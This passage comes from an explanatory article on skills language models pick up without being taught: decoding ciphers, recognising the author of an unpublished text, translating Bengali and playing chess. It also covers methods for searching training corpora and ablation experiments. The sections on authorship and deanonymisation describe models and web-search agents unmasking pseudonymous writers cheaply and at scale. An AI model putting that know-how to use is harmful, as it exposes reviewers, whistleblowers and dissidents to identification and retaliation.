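The test phrase may also make some of these counts too high. "Abracadabra" has an unusual pattern of repeated letters, so a model could recognise the word from the pattern without decoding any symbols. This is unlikely to explain Claude's reading of the musical notation, because the blog post's six messages show that Claude could read ordinary sentences in it.

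Models may also have learned the mapping from direct examples. The blog post accepts that the mapping could occur often in training data but suggests no source. No one has identified a collection of English text in Byzantine musical symbols, and the ability appears in several families of models, which makes one obscure source less likely. More plausibly, models learned how bytes relate to letters from other material, and the skill is a by-product. Researchers could test this on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, which read 24 of Erziev's schemes without a hint. Its weights and tokenizer are public, so they could check whether the schemes it reads are the ones that leave the last byte visible.

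## A skill users noticed after release: recognising who wrote a text

Users brought author recognition to wide attention, whereas McCoy and colleagues built their cipher tests to check a prediction about rare data. In April 2026, people trying out Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, found that it could sometimes name them from short passages they had written but never published.

### The first reports

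The journalist Kelsey Piper privately tested new models by giving each one 1,000 words of her unpublished writing and asking who wrote it (SFist, 2026). They usually gave a wrong but flattering name. On 17 April she announced that Opus 4.7 had correctly named her.

In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper (2026) then described a wider set of tests. Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of a draft column about the television series *Servant of the People*. For the same text, OpenAI's ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Google's Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, both well-known bloggers. Opus 4.7 also recognised her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to identify her. ChatGPT also identified her from the review and the essay, so the skill was not unique to Claude.

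To rule out a leak of her identity, Piper ran the tests in a private mode with the memory feature off, asked a friend to repeat them on his computer, and tried again through the API, the interface programmers use to send text to a model. Claude still named her. Saved settings can distort this kind of test. One reader who commented on her article at first got other names, and noticed that most of them came from a list of favourite writers in the reader's own preferences. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly answered "Kelsey Piper".

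Other writers had similar results. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the journalist Megan McArdle, who gave Opus 4.7 shorter and shorter pieces of her unpublished fiction. To identify her, it needed 1,441 words of a romance novel she had started almost 20 years before and 1,132 words of a more recent science fiction novel. According to a longer excerpt in FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), it needed fewer words from a eulogy for her mother.

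Patrick Stevens, a self-described minor internet presence, is a more surprising case than Piper and McArdle, who have published a great deal. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens used two paragraphs about a Brazilian jiu-jitsu move, a subject he had mentioned publicly in perhaps three passing comments, and Opus 4.7 reliably named him. He also told Claude, in an introduction to the prompt, that it had identified the same person before from published writing. Claude did not name him from the introduction alone, but the introduction may have narrowed the field to people who publish online and experiment with language models.

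### What users' reports can show

These results are unlikely to be luck. The models had no list of names to choose from, so a random guess would almost never be right. The reports are good evidence that Opus 4.7 could recognise some writers from text it had not seen.

Users' reports don't show how often Claude identifies an author correctly. Each test covered a few texts by one person, usually someone with a lot of writing online, and people are more likely to post about a success than a failure. Suppose 1,000 people try the test, Claude names ten of them, and only those ten write about it. Every published result would be a success, even though the success rate was 1%.

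Some people published failures. Piper tried passages by friends who had little public writing, and Claude could not name them. Werdmüller reported in *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing* that Claude identified him from an essay on the open social web, a regular topic of his, but not from a piece of his short fiction. Several people who repeated Stevens's test on their own writing got wrong names or refusals. The original test also worked at least 90% of the time one day and only about 15% the next, and nobody found out why.

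The reports also lack a check for false positives. If Claude tends to answer "Kelsey Piper" for any thoughtful essay, it will be right about all of Piper's essays without recognising her style. At least one user reported that Claude had attributed the user's own blog post to Piper. Another reader of Piper's article suggested that Claude might name her too readily because its training data showed her playing this guessing game. That is less likely if, as she said, she kept the test secret until a model passed it.

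### A study of 18,677 texts

A fair estimate of the success rate requires a large set of texts, chosen before anyone knows which ones a model will recognise. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, assembled 18,677 texts that were either private or too recent to be in the models' pretraining data. The models received one text at a time, without web search, candidate names or writing samples. The researchers ran nearly all the tests through APIs. In an early trial with a coding tool, the model had quoted the account holder's email address when asked who wrote one of that person's texts.

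Most of the texts were anonymous reviews of papers submitted to the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). There were 15,136 of them, by 3,342 reviewers. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Hal Daumé III, who had co-chaired the conference's programme, ran this part of the study alone to keep the reviews confidential.

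| Model | ICML reviews with the reviewer named correctly |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% |

Someone picking at random from a full list of the reviewers would be right about 0.03% of the time. The study therefore confirms what the users reported, on a sample that nobody selected for success. Machine learning researchers publish a lot online, though, and other groups were harder to identify. Fable 5.2 found the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and named 26% of the 860 users at least once. Short texts were also harder. The model identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words, compared with 43% of those over 4,000 words, so Piper's 125 words were not a typical case.

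### Subject matter and style

Several people who tried Opus 4.7 suspected that it relied more on what they wrote about than on how they wrote. One asked it for five guesses at the author of each of several articles. The first guess was always right, but the others were all writers from the same online community, often with quite different styles. When Claude failed to identify one of Piper's friends from messages in a private chat channel, it guessed two other members of the channel, one of them Piper. She thinks friends pick up one another's habits of style, but they also share interests, which could explain the guesses too.

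The models' own explanations don't settle how they recognise an author. In *Ask an LLM*, Carrigan gave Claude Opus 4.5 a page of an unpublished draft, and the first clue it listed was a citation of the sociologist Margaret Archer and the use of her terminology. This is plausible, but a model can also invent a reason after the fact. Claude justified one correct guess about Piper by saying that effective altruists famously love the film she had reviewed, but Piper doubts that they do.

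Desai and colleagues used 34 recent papers about language technology to test how much a paper's subject reveals about who wrote it. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords describing a paper's topic and asked for two researchers who work on that problem. One of the names belonged to an author of the paper 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%, so a detailed description of the research problem was enough for about half the papers. When asked who wrote the full text, the model named an author of 76% of the papers. The rise to 76% doesn't measure style alone, because a full paper also contains more detail about the work and sometimes cites the authors' earlier papers. Such citations are strong clues. In a set of public reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work, but 17% of those who did not.

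To better isolate style, the researchers had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while preserving the meaning. On a separate set of private reviews, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%. On papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%. Style seems to matter a lot for reviews, where many people write about similar things in a similar format, and much less for papers, whose content is more distinctive. Rewriting may also have removed some details that identified the author, in which case these drops overstate the effect of style.

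Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, used a different design and found that subject had a large effect. They gave two older open models the title and abstract of a paper and five names, one of them the paper's last author. Qwen2.5-72B picked the right name 69% of the time when the other four people came from a broad mix of fields, but 42% when they worked on similar topics. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the model could still tell some researchers within a field apart.

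The list of names made this task much easier than the one Piper set. In a pilot without a list, the models' answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. The paper presents the model's 42% as a nearly fourfold improvement over the 11% that graduate researchers scored on the same task. The human score is a poor baseline because it is below chance, which suggests a problem with the human test.

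### What web search adds

The results so far are for models without web search. A model that can search needs much less stored information about the author, because it can look up the facts a text reveals. When one user tried Opus 4.7 on an old unpublished exchange, it gave no name without search but gave the right name after 26 searches.

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues studied this on a larger scale in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). They summarised the posts of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed names and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search identified 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. The agent also apparently identified 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had published with some details removed, though the researchers could only check these matches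 by hand.

The study mostly measures how well an agent can identify people from facts such as their jobs and interests, rather than from their writing style, because the agent worked from a summary of everything a person had posted. The Hacker News users were also easier to identify than most people, since they had chosen to reveal who they were.

In a separate test that matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, Lermen and colleagues also measured the effect of the number of candidates. With a confidence threshold that made nine out of ten matches correct, their system found 68% of the correct accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. That share fell slowly as the pool grew, which suggests that researchers can infer little from a list of five names about how safe people are from identification in a large crowd, unless they also vary the length of the list.

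### Why predicting text rewards recognising its author

Writers differ in vocabulary, punctuation, opinions and favourite subjects, so a model can predict a text better if it can tell who is writing. If a stands for a possible author, the probability of the next token is

P(next token | text so far) = Σₐ P(a | text so far) × P(next token | text so far, a)

A model does not have to calculate this sum explicitly. But if its predictions take the likely author into account, its loss will be lower than if they ignore the author. Bayes' rule gives the first factor:

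P(a | text so far) ∝ P(text so far | a) × P(a)

A made-up example shows why a short passage can be enough to identify its author. Suppose one token in ten is twice as likely in a certain author's writing as in a typical writer's, and the other tokens are equally likely in both. Knowing the author lowers the loss by one bit on each distinctive token. Piper's 125 words are about 180 tokens, so about 18 would be distinctive. If those 18 were independent, together they would favour the author over a typical writer by 2¹⁸, or about 260,000, to one. Real text is less regular, and some tokens would count against the right author.

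The factor P(a) is the probability the model assigns to author a before reading the text. It is higher for people who write a lot, which may be why the model's wrong guesses are so often famous bloggers.

To name an author as well as infer one, a model has to learn names, and web pages teach those too. An article usually has a byline and a forum comment has a username. Correctly predicting a name that comes after the text lowers the loss directly, while a name that comes first helps the model predict the style that follows. The same associations could therefore support both recognition and imitation, and Desai and colleagues found that the two abilities tend to occur together. They gave Opus 5.5 the usernames and forums of several hundred Reddit users, asked it to write two comments in each user's style, and then asked it who had written them. It named the intended user at least once for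 45% of the accounts that it both rated as familiar and had identified from real comments, but never for accounts that it had neither rated as familiar nor identified.

Unlike with rot-13, training gives a model constant practice at inferring authors, because almost every page on the web has one. Only the knowledge of each particular author comes from a tiny share of the corpus.

### How much of a person's writing is enough

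If recognition depends on that knowledge, it should improve with the amount of a person's text in the training data. The developers do not disclose their training data, so Desai and colleagues used indirect measures, including the model's own rating, from 0 to 3, of its familiarity with a name. The table gives Fable 5.2's results.

| Writers | Measure of exposure | Texts attributed correctly |
|---|---|---|
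| Reddit users | No posts in that forum in the past year | 2% |
| Reddit users | 1 to 50 posts | 13% |
| Reddit users | More than 500 posts | 69% |
| Fiction writers | No profile on the book site Goodreads | 4% |
| Fiction writers | 1,000 to 10,000 ratings on Goodreads | 50% |
| Fiction writers | More than 10,000 ratings | 100% |
| ICML reviewers | Familiarity rated 0 | 0% |
| ICML reviewers | Familiarity rated 3 | 76% |

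Accuracy on factual questions similarly rises as more documents mention the answer. But these measures only approximate the amount of training text. The researchers also counted how often each ICML reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in Dolma, a public corpus. The correlation between this count and Fable 5.2's accuracy was 0.31, which is modest but higher than for the reviewer's number of papers (0.13) or citations (0.11). More famous writers may also have more text written about them, not just by them. Nobody has retrained a large model without one person's writing to see whether it can still recognise that person's texts.

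More reasoning can partly make up for limited exposure to a writer's work. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest, while on very familiar accounts it stayed near 90%. The model evidently has some knowledge of lesser-known writers that is hard to retrieve, so a test at low reasoning effort would underestimate the skill.

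Gloire and Mitra's results seem to contradict the link with exposure, because their models did about equally well on each paper's most and least published authors. At a given confidence level, the models' shortlist included the right person 54% of the time for the most published authors and 52% for the least published. But the shortlist contained about two of the five names, so chance alone would give about 40%, which left little room for a difference to appear.

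### Later models and the developers

The skill did not improve steadily with each release. When Stevens's test was repeated on the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, the model refused more often and never gave the right name. Some users suspected that Anthropic had trained it to hold back, while others pointed out that it had also become worse at unrelated tasks. Results for Opus 4.8 also varied between users. By the autumn the skill was clearly back. Fable 5.2, released in November, correctly identified who wrote nearly twice as many Reddit comments as Opus 5.5, which was less than two months older. Gwern's *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory*, whose title uses a popular nickname for the skill, lists further reports about Opus 4.7 and one about Fable.

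Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publication. Neither company appears to have said publicly whether it trained its models to recognise authors, or whether its own searches for unexpected skills had found this one. Outsiders can therefore only infer that the skill was unintended. It has little obvious commercial value, it could embarrass a company that sells private conversations with a chatbot, and ordinary pretraining is enough to explain it. But they can't rule out that later training rewarded it.

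### Risks to anonymity

People who review papers, report misconduct or write under a pseudonym often rely on readers not knowing who they are. Even a success rate of 31% or 55% can threaten them, because a model's confidence indicates which answers to trust. When Fable 5.2 reported a confidence of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time. A wrong answer could also expose an innocent person to retaliation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 5.1% of its answers, compared with 0.3% for Fable 5.2.

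People with little public writing are safer for now, at least from a model working without search, but search weakens that protection. Lermen and colleagues argue that the main change is the cost, because their agent used the same clues as a skilled human investigator but cost only $1 to $4 per profile. Governments, for example, could afford to identify many dissidents at once instead of only a few.

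Writers have few defences. Deleting old posts does not remove what existing models have learned from them, and having an AI rewrite a text helps only partly. Developers can do more by training models to refuse to identify authors. In the main tests by Desai and colleagues, the two Claude models refused most often, but on fewer than 2% of the texts. Under a different setup, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for about a quarter of the Reddit comments, so a higher refusal rate is possible. Refusing does not remove the skill, though, and it cannot stop someone who runs an open model of similar ability on their own computer.

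## Searching training corpora for the examples behind a skill

Outsiders who tested models on ciphers and unsigned texts could not tell where a model had learned a skill, because they could only guess what was in its training data. An auditor with access to the corpus can search it for examples of the skill, as Radford and colleagues did when they found French in GPT-2's data. This is difficult mainly because a modern corpus has trillions of tokens.

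### Keywords and encoded words

The simplest search counts the pages that contain a keyword or match a pattern. This method, which McCoy and colleagues used on C4, misses pages that use a cipher without naming it, such as forum posts that hide spoilers in rot-13.

An auditor can find the encoded text itself by searching for the encoded forms of common words. In rot-13, "the" becomes "gur" and "and" becomes "naq". Short words produce some false matches, such as Gur, a family of West African languages, so searching for pairs of words is safer. "Of the" becomes "bs gur" and "in the" becomes "va gur", and most long English passages contain at least one of these pairs. The method works equally well for rare ciphers that few pages name, such as rot-2, in which "of the" becomes "qh vjg".

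Searching Base64 text for a word requires three search strings, because Base64 encodes bytes in groups of three and the result depends on where in a group the word starts. For each starting position, the table shows the six characters that always appear when the encoded text contains "the" with a space on either side.

| Bytes between the last complete group of three and the first space | Characters to search for |
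|---|---|
| 0 | IHRoZS |
| 1 | B0aGUg |
| 2 | gdGhlI |

A random base64 string has about a one in 69 billion chance (1 in 64⁶) of matching one of these at any given position. The search therefore separates encoded English from images and access keys, which are also often in base64 but teach a model little about decoding sentences.

The auditor still has to think of an encoding before searching for it. An example is probably more useful to a model when the plain text appears next to the encoded text, but the matches don't show whether it does, so someone has to open the pages and check.

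### How an index finds any string

Scanning a whole corpus for every new string is slow, so researchers can build an index once and search that instead. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes an index that counts strings of any length in a corpus of more than a trillion tokens. The index uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there.

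Their toy example is the string "aabaca". It has six suffixes, one running from each letter to the end. In alphabetical order, they are:

| Row | Suffix | Starting position, counting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 5 |
| 2 | aabaca | 0 |
| 3 | abaca | 1 |
| 4 | aca | 3 |
| 5 | baca | 2 |
| 6 | ca | 4 |

The suffix array is the column of starting positions. Sorting groups the suffixes that begin with the same letters. To count the letter "a", the program finds the first and last suffixes that begin with it. These are in rows 1 and 4, so the letter occurs four times. The starting positions in those four rows give the location of each occurrence.

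The program checks the middle entry of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the string, and repeats. Doubling the size of the corpus adds only one step, so finding a place in a list of 1.4 trillion entries takes about 41 steps.

Infini-gram sorts tokens instead of letters. It uses two bytes to store each token and five to store each position, so the index for RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, takes up about 10 terabytes. One machine built the index in about two days, and counting a string's occurrences then took less than 20 milliseconds on average. A table of every five-token string in a corpus of that size would take up 28 terabytes and could not count longer strings. Infini-gram can also combine searches, so an auditor could search for documents that contain both "bs gur" and "naq".

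Sorting by token causes a problem with base64, because a tokenizer may split the same characters differently depending on what surrounds them. The string "B0aGUg" usually sits inside a much longer string, and the search will miss it if one of the corpus's tokens starts before the "B" or continues past the final "g". A slower scan of the raw text would be more reliable. Rot-13 keeps the spaces between words, so its common words should be easier to find by token.

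### Matching a model's output to its training text

An auditor can also start from something a model wrote. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, highlights passages in a response from one of the institute's open OLMo models that appear word for word in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, reported that for one of these models the tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, from all stages of training, in an average of 4.46 seconds per response.

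OLMoTrace first finds the longest match that starts at each token of the response. This takes only one search per token, because the text with the longest matching opening is right next to where the rest of the response would go in the sorted index. In the toy example, "abad" would go between "abaca" and "aca". It shares its first three letters with "abaca" and only the first with "aca", so the longest match is "aba". The tool discards matches that lie inside longer ones, and no match can continue past the end of a sentence.

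It then keeps the most distinctive matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. These are the matches whose token frequencies, multiplied together, give the lowest products, and they tend to be long or contain unusual words. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, merges any overlaps, and ranks the documents by how well their words fit the prompt and the response. When GPT-4o rated the relevance of these documents from 0 to 3, the top document scored 1.82 on average and the top five scored 1.50.

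OLMoTrace can also show which stage of training a match comes from. In one example, a model solved a problem from a 2024 American mathematics competition. The tool found one line of the model's calculation, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, in the data used after pretraining. Developers usually choose that data to teach particular skills, so the match suggests that they targeted this kind of math. It does not show that the model copied the solution, since the same line could appear in many problems.

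Liu and colleagues warn users of OLMoTrace not to assume that a matching document caused the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, illustrates the tool with a short biography of Celine Dion. One matching phrase was "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The match alone cannot establish that the model memorised the phrase, although the review describes the process as identifying memorised content. Many pages about Dion probably give the same facts in similar words, so the model might have written the phrase even if the matching page had not been in its training data.

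Exact matching also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables and functions. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked, because each changed name broke a long match into short pieces that appeared in many files.

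Decoding is an even harder case, because the output looks nothing like the examples that teach the skill. If a model decodes "jul qvq gur puvpxra" as "why did the chicken", OLMoTrace will find jokes about chickens, not pages in rot-13. Asking the model to encode a sentence would work better, because its answer could match encoded text in the corpus. But if the model had learned the rule from other sentences, there might still be no long match. Gradient-based methods, which estimate how much each document affected the model, do not depend on shared wording, but Liu and colleagues thought they required too much computation for trillions of tokens.

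### How accuracy depends on the number of documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, had earlier counted documents about a fact regardless of their wording. They ran 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora through software that recognises named people, places and things, which took about three weeks. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they then counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence.

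The counts were rough. The researchers picked 300 questions and read one matching document for each. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

Even so, the counts were a good guide to accuracy. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Counting both names together was important because, among questions whose two names appeared together fewer than five times, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them did not correlate with accuracy.

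The evidence suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder than questions about common ones. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did better on the questions about rare facts, and so did models when the prompt included the right passage.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4. They then removed every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions with few relevant documents, because the first model had rarely answered those correctly either.

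This is good evidence that the documents mattered, but the test was not perfectly controlled. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. The researchers compared only the questions whose documents they had removed, so they could not separate the effect of losing those documents from the effect of losing so much other text. A third model, trained after removing a random 30% of C4, would have helped separate the two.

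These counts also don't measure how many examples a skill needs. Learning where Dante was born doesn't help a model with another poet's birthplace, whereas every page in rot-13 demonstrates the same 26 letter replacements. Kandpal and colleagues left open whether other kinds of task follow the same pattern as factual questions.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews later research that helps explain why a model may fail on something its corpus contains. A fact's average effect on the model's parameters during training is proportional to how often the fact appears, and later updates from more common material can overwrite that effect. Tokenizers also tend to split rare names into fragments, which makes the names harder to learn.

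Other causes mainly affect what a model writes rather than what it has learned. Post-training can make it hedge on obscure questions, and common methods of choosing the next token rule out unlikely tokens, some of which may belong to the right answer.

Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare facts, assuming that only the model's size changed. More reasoning can also help, as it did when Claude Fable 5.2 had to identify little-known Reddit users.

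### How large a random sample must be

These searches all require a string or a name to look for. To discover kinds of document that nobody has thought of, an auditor can examine a random sample, but rare kinds are easy to miss. If a kind of document makes up a share p of the corpus, the chance that a random sample of n documents contains none is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this must fall to 0.05, which gives

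n ≈ ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

If the kind occurs once in ten million documents, the sample needs about 30 million.

| Documents sampled | Chance of at least one example |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% |
| 10 million | 63% |
| 30 million | 95% |
| 46 million | 99% |

By the same formula, an auditor who reads 1,000 random documents without finding any base64 can be fairly confident only that it appears in fewer than about one in 330 documents.

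A kind of document that makes up only one in ten million could still matter. The 3.1 billion documents used to pretrain OLMo 2 would include about 300 examples of it. By comparison, McCoy and colleagues found only 148 instances of Pig Latin in the Pile.

Nobody can read a sample of 30 million documents, so software would have to do most of the sorting. The sample would contain three of the rare documents on average. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of the others, the auditor would have to find those three among 30,000 false alarms. It is more practical to use samples to discover moderately rare kinds of text, and an index to count any text that contains a recognisable string.

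### Google's claims about Bengali

In 2022 and 2023, Google executives presented Bengali as an example of what the company's language model PaLM could do without being taught. At Google's developer conference, chief executive Sundar Pichai (2022) showed PaLM answering questions in Bengali and said that it "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English".

The claim grew when the television programme *60 Minutes* covered it. In the transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023), the narrator says that a Google program adapted to Bengali, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then says that after very little prompting "it can now translate all of Bengali". A CBS spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the program was PaLM, though viewers could easily have thought it was Google's chatbot Bard.

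PaLM was trained on some Bengali, contrary to the statement that it was not. BuzzFeed News reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, had pointed to Google's paper on PaLM, which put Bengali at 0.026% of the training data. A Google spokesperson replied that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali, and that it had not trained the model to translate or to answer questions.

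Pichai's narrower statement was also wrong. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched PaLM's training data for bilingual text. They used software to label each word's language and then look for sentences in different languages with similar meanings. They found 826,933 passages entirely in Bengali and 64,012 that mixed Bengali with English. Of the mixed passages, 16,138 contained at least one sentence and its translation, for a total of 43,046 pairs. Some of the pairs are probably mistakes, but it is very unlikely that all of them are.

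Bengali made up about one part in 3,800 of PaLM's training data, almost the same share as French in GPT-2's corpus. But PaLM's corpus had 780 billion tokens, so about 200 million of them were Bengali. A percentage alone can make the amount of training text look negligible when it is not.

The evidence still supports the claim that Google did not set out to teach PaLM to translate Bengali, since Briakou and colleagues describe the bilingual text as incidental. Translation may therefore have been an unintended skill, but the model had direct examples to learn from. Its knowledge of Bengali itself is a poorer example of an unintended skill, because Google deliberately trained PaLM on text in many languages.

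Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how Google had tested it. Briakou and colleagues partly answer her with a test of PaLM on 1,012 sentences from Wikipedia. When they asked for translations from English with a standard prompt, PaLM replied in Bengali only 67% of the time. With five examples in the prompt, it always did, and its score rose from 27.8 to 47.2 on a 100-point scale of similarity to a human translation. Manyika was right that a little prompting helped a lot, but five examples could not have taught the model Bengali, so they must have mostly brought out what it had already learned.

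### Chess and OpenAI's selected games

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. Users gave it the moves of a chess game in PGN, a standard notation, and found that it could continue the game well. One user estimated its strength at about 1,800 on the Elo rating scale and reported that 99.7% of its roughly 8,000 moves were legal. This was surprising because, as *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) explains, earlier machine learning models that were good at chess had been explicitly designed to play games.

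Three months later, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, and only those with players rated 1,800 or higher. This detail appeared in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper about using weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

OpenAI did not explain why it included the games. But it selected them by the strength of the players, which a developer has little reason to do unless it cares about the quality of the chess. OpenAI therefore probably intended GPT-4 to learn chess.

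The disclosure does not cover GPT-3.5. OpenAI plausibly used similar games for both models, and the newer model's estimated rating of 1,800 seems to fit. But the match may be a coincidence, because 1,800 is the minimum rating for games in the data, not the average, and ratings from different sources are not directly comparable.

Training data also cannot explain all the differences between models. The blogger Dynomight tested 13 models against the chess program Stockfish on its lowest setting. According to a forum post by Rauno, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did far better than the others. Rauno also mentions Adam Karvonen's finding that GPT-4 lost many of its games against gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by proposing illegal moves, even though GPT-4's training data certainly included selected chess games.

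The chat format may have hidden some of GPT-4's skill at chess. Willison (2024), in *21st November 2024*, summarises Dynomight's later theory that models play much worse when the game is presented as a conversation instead of a text to continue. Dynomight supported this with extensive prompt experiments on GPT-4o. An auditor who knew only that GPT-4 played badly might have wrongly concluded that its training corpus contained few games.

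### Closed corpora and their substitutes

Outsiders know about the chess games only because OpenAI chose to mention them. When researchers can't access a corpus, they often search an open one instead and assume that the two are similar. To study GPT-3, Kandpal and colleagues counted documents in OpenWebText, a public collection of pages linked on Reddit, and scaled the counts up to the size of GPT-3's training data. They put the results in an appendix because the estimates were uncertain.

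The assumption seems reasonable for common kinds of facts, because a fact that is well documented in one large corpus is usually well documented in another. Kandpal and colleagues ranked questions by the number of relevant documents in each of their five corpora. The correlations between the rankings were between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order.

A substitute corpus may be less reliable for ciphers than for ordinary text, because corpora are likely to differ more in how they treat unusual text. A filter that removes non-English pages, like the one OpenAI used for GPT-2, could discard a page of rot-13 but would keep an article about Dante. An open corpus also cannot show what a developer bought, wrote or selected for itself. Finding no examples in a substitute corpus is therefore weak evidence that a model learned the skill without any.

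Searching the corpus a model was trained on can show that it contained examples of a skill, but not that the model learned the skill from them. The forums where people use rot-13 may also contain puzzles and discussions of codes, and a model could have learned part of the skill from those. To find out which text the model needed, developers would have to retrain it without some of that text.

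## Experiments that add or remove rare examples and retrain the model

To test whether a model needed certain examples, researchers can train a second model on the same corpus without them and see what the first model can do that the second can't. They call this an ablation. A fair ablation replaces the removed text with other text, so that both models train for equally long. Kandpal and colleagues did not replace the documents about rare facts that they removed from C4.

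Retraining even a model with 1.35 billion parameters can take about 6,000 hours on a data-centre chip, so nearly all the evidence comes from models much smaller than commercial ones.

### Removing translations

Researchers have studied translation the most. Briakou and colleagues searched PaLM's corpus for bilingual text in English and 44 other languages, including Bengali. They classed 1.4% of all passages as bilingual and found at least one sentence with its translation in 0.34% of all passages, which together contained more than 30 million translated pairs. They then read 100 of the passages that mixed English and French. About 20 were translations in the ordinary sense, and another 20 had related content in both languages. Most of the rest contained foreign names, conversations that switched languages, or unrelated text from one web page.

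PaLM has 540 billion parameters, so the researchers trained much smaller models on a sample of its corpus. Text with translations made up 0.5% of the sample. For the ablation, they replaced it with bilingual text that contained no detected translations. The table shows average BLEU scores for translation from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English.

| Model size | Examples in the prompt | Trained with translations | Trained without |
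|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | None | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 billion parameters | Five | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion parameters | None | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 8 billion parameters | Five | 30.4 | 27.4 |

Without examples in the prompt, the smaller model lost 59% of its score and the larger one lost 7.5%. Both trained on the same amount of text, so the difference comes from their size. Briakou and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of weak evidence, such as words that look alike in two languages. When they removed all the text they had identified as bilingual or foreign, the larger model still scored 17.3 on these four languages. It managed this only for languages written in the Latin alphabet, which fits their explanation. But their software missed some foreign text, and the larger model may have learned more from what was left.

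Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested which kind of bilingual page matters. They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on equal amounts of English and either French, German or Spanish. To find bilingual pages, they used a program to label the language of each sentence and had a larger language model check the 5% of pages that seemed mixed. About 2% of the corpus was bilingual.

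Only 14% of the bilingual pages contained translations, from sources such as thesis abstracts, dictionaries and holiday rental listings. Another 72% switched between languages without translating, as people do on forums, and the rest combined unrelated text. The researchers removed all the bilingual pages and then restored one kind at a time.

| Training text | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| All pages | 22.3 |
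| No bilingual pages | 9.8 |
| Translations restored | 20.2 |
| Language switching restored | 12.4 |

These are the paper's printed averages. Averaging its scores for individual languages gives slightly higher results for the last three rows, by up to 1.4 points, but the pattern is the same. Restoring translations, which made up only about 0.3% of the corpus, brought back most of the skill. Pages that switched between languages were five times as common, but restoring them helped much less.

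When asked to translate English into German, with five examples in the prompt, the models trained without bilingual pages replied in German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on all pages. Most of their other replies repeated the English. Their German replies were also less precise. One translated "kids" as the German word for "family", and another left out "immediately".

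These models still did about as well as before on tests of reasoning and on a test that asks a question in one language about a passage in another. Inside the models, sentences with the same meaning still had similar representations in both languages, but individual words matched their translations less often. A model can apparently learn roughly what a foreign sentence means from separate texts in each language, but it needs translations to learn which words correspond.

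The results support the idea that GPT-2 learned to translate partly from the stray translation pairs in its 10 megabytes of French, because its largest version was about the same size as these models. If the effect of such pairs kept shrinking as models grew, removing all 30 million from PaLM's training data might have made little difference, since PaLM has 540 billion parameters. But two model sizes are not enough to establish such a trend.

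### Pairs and direction

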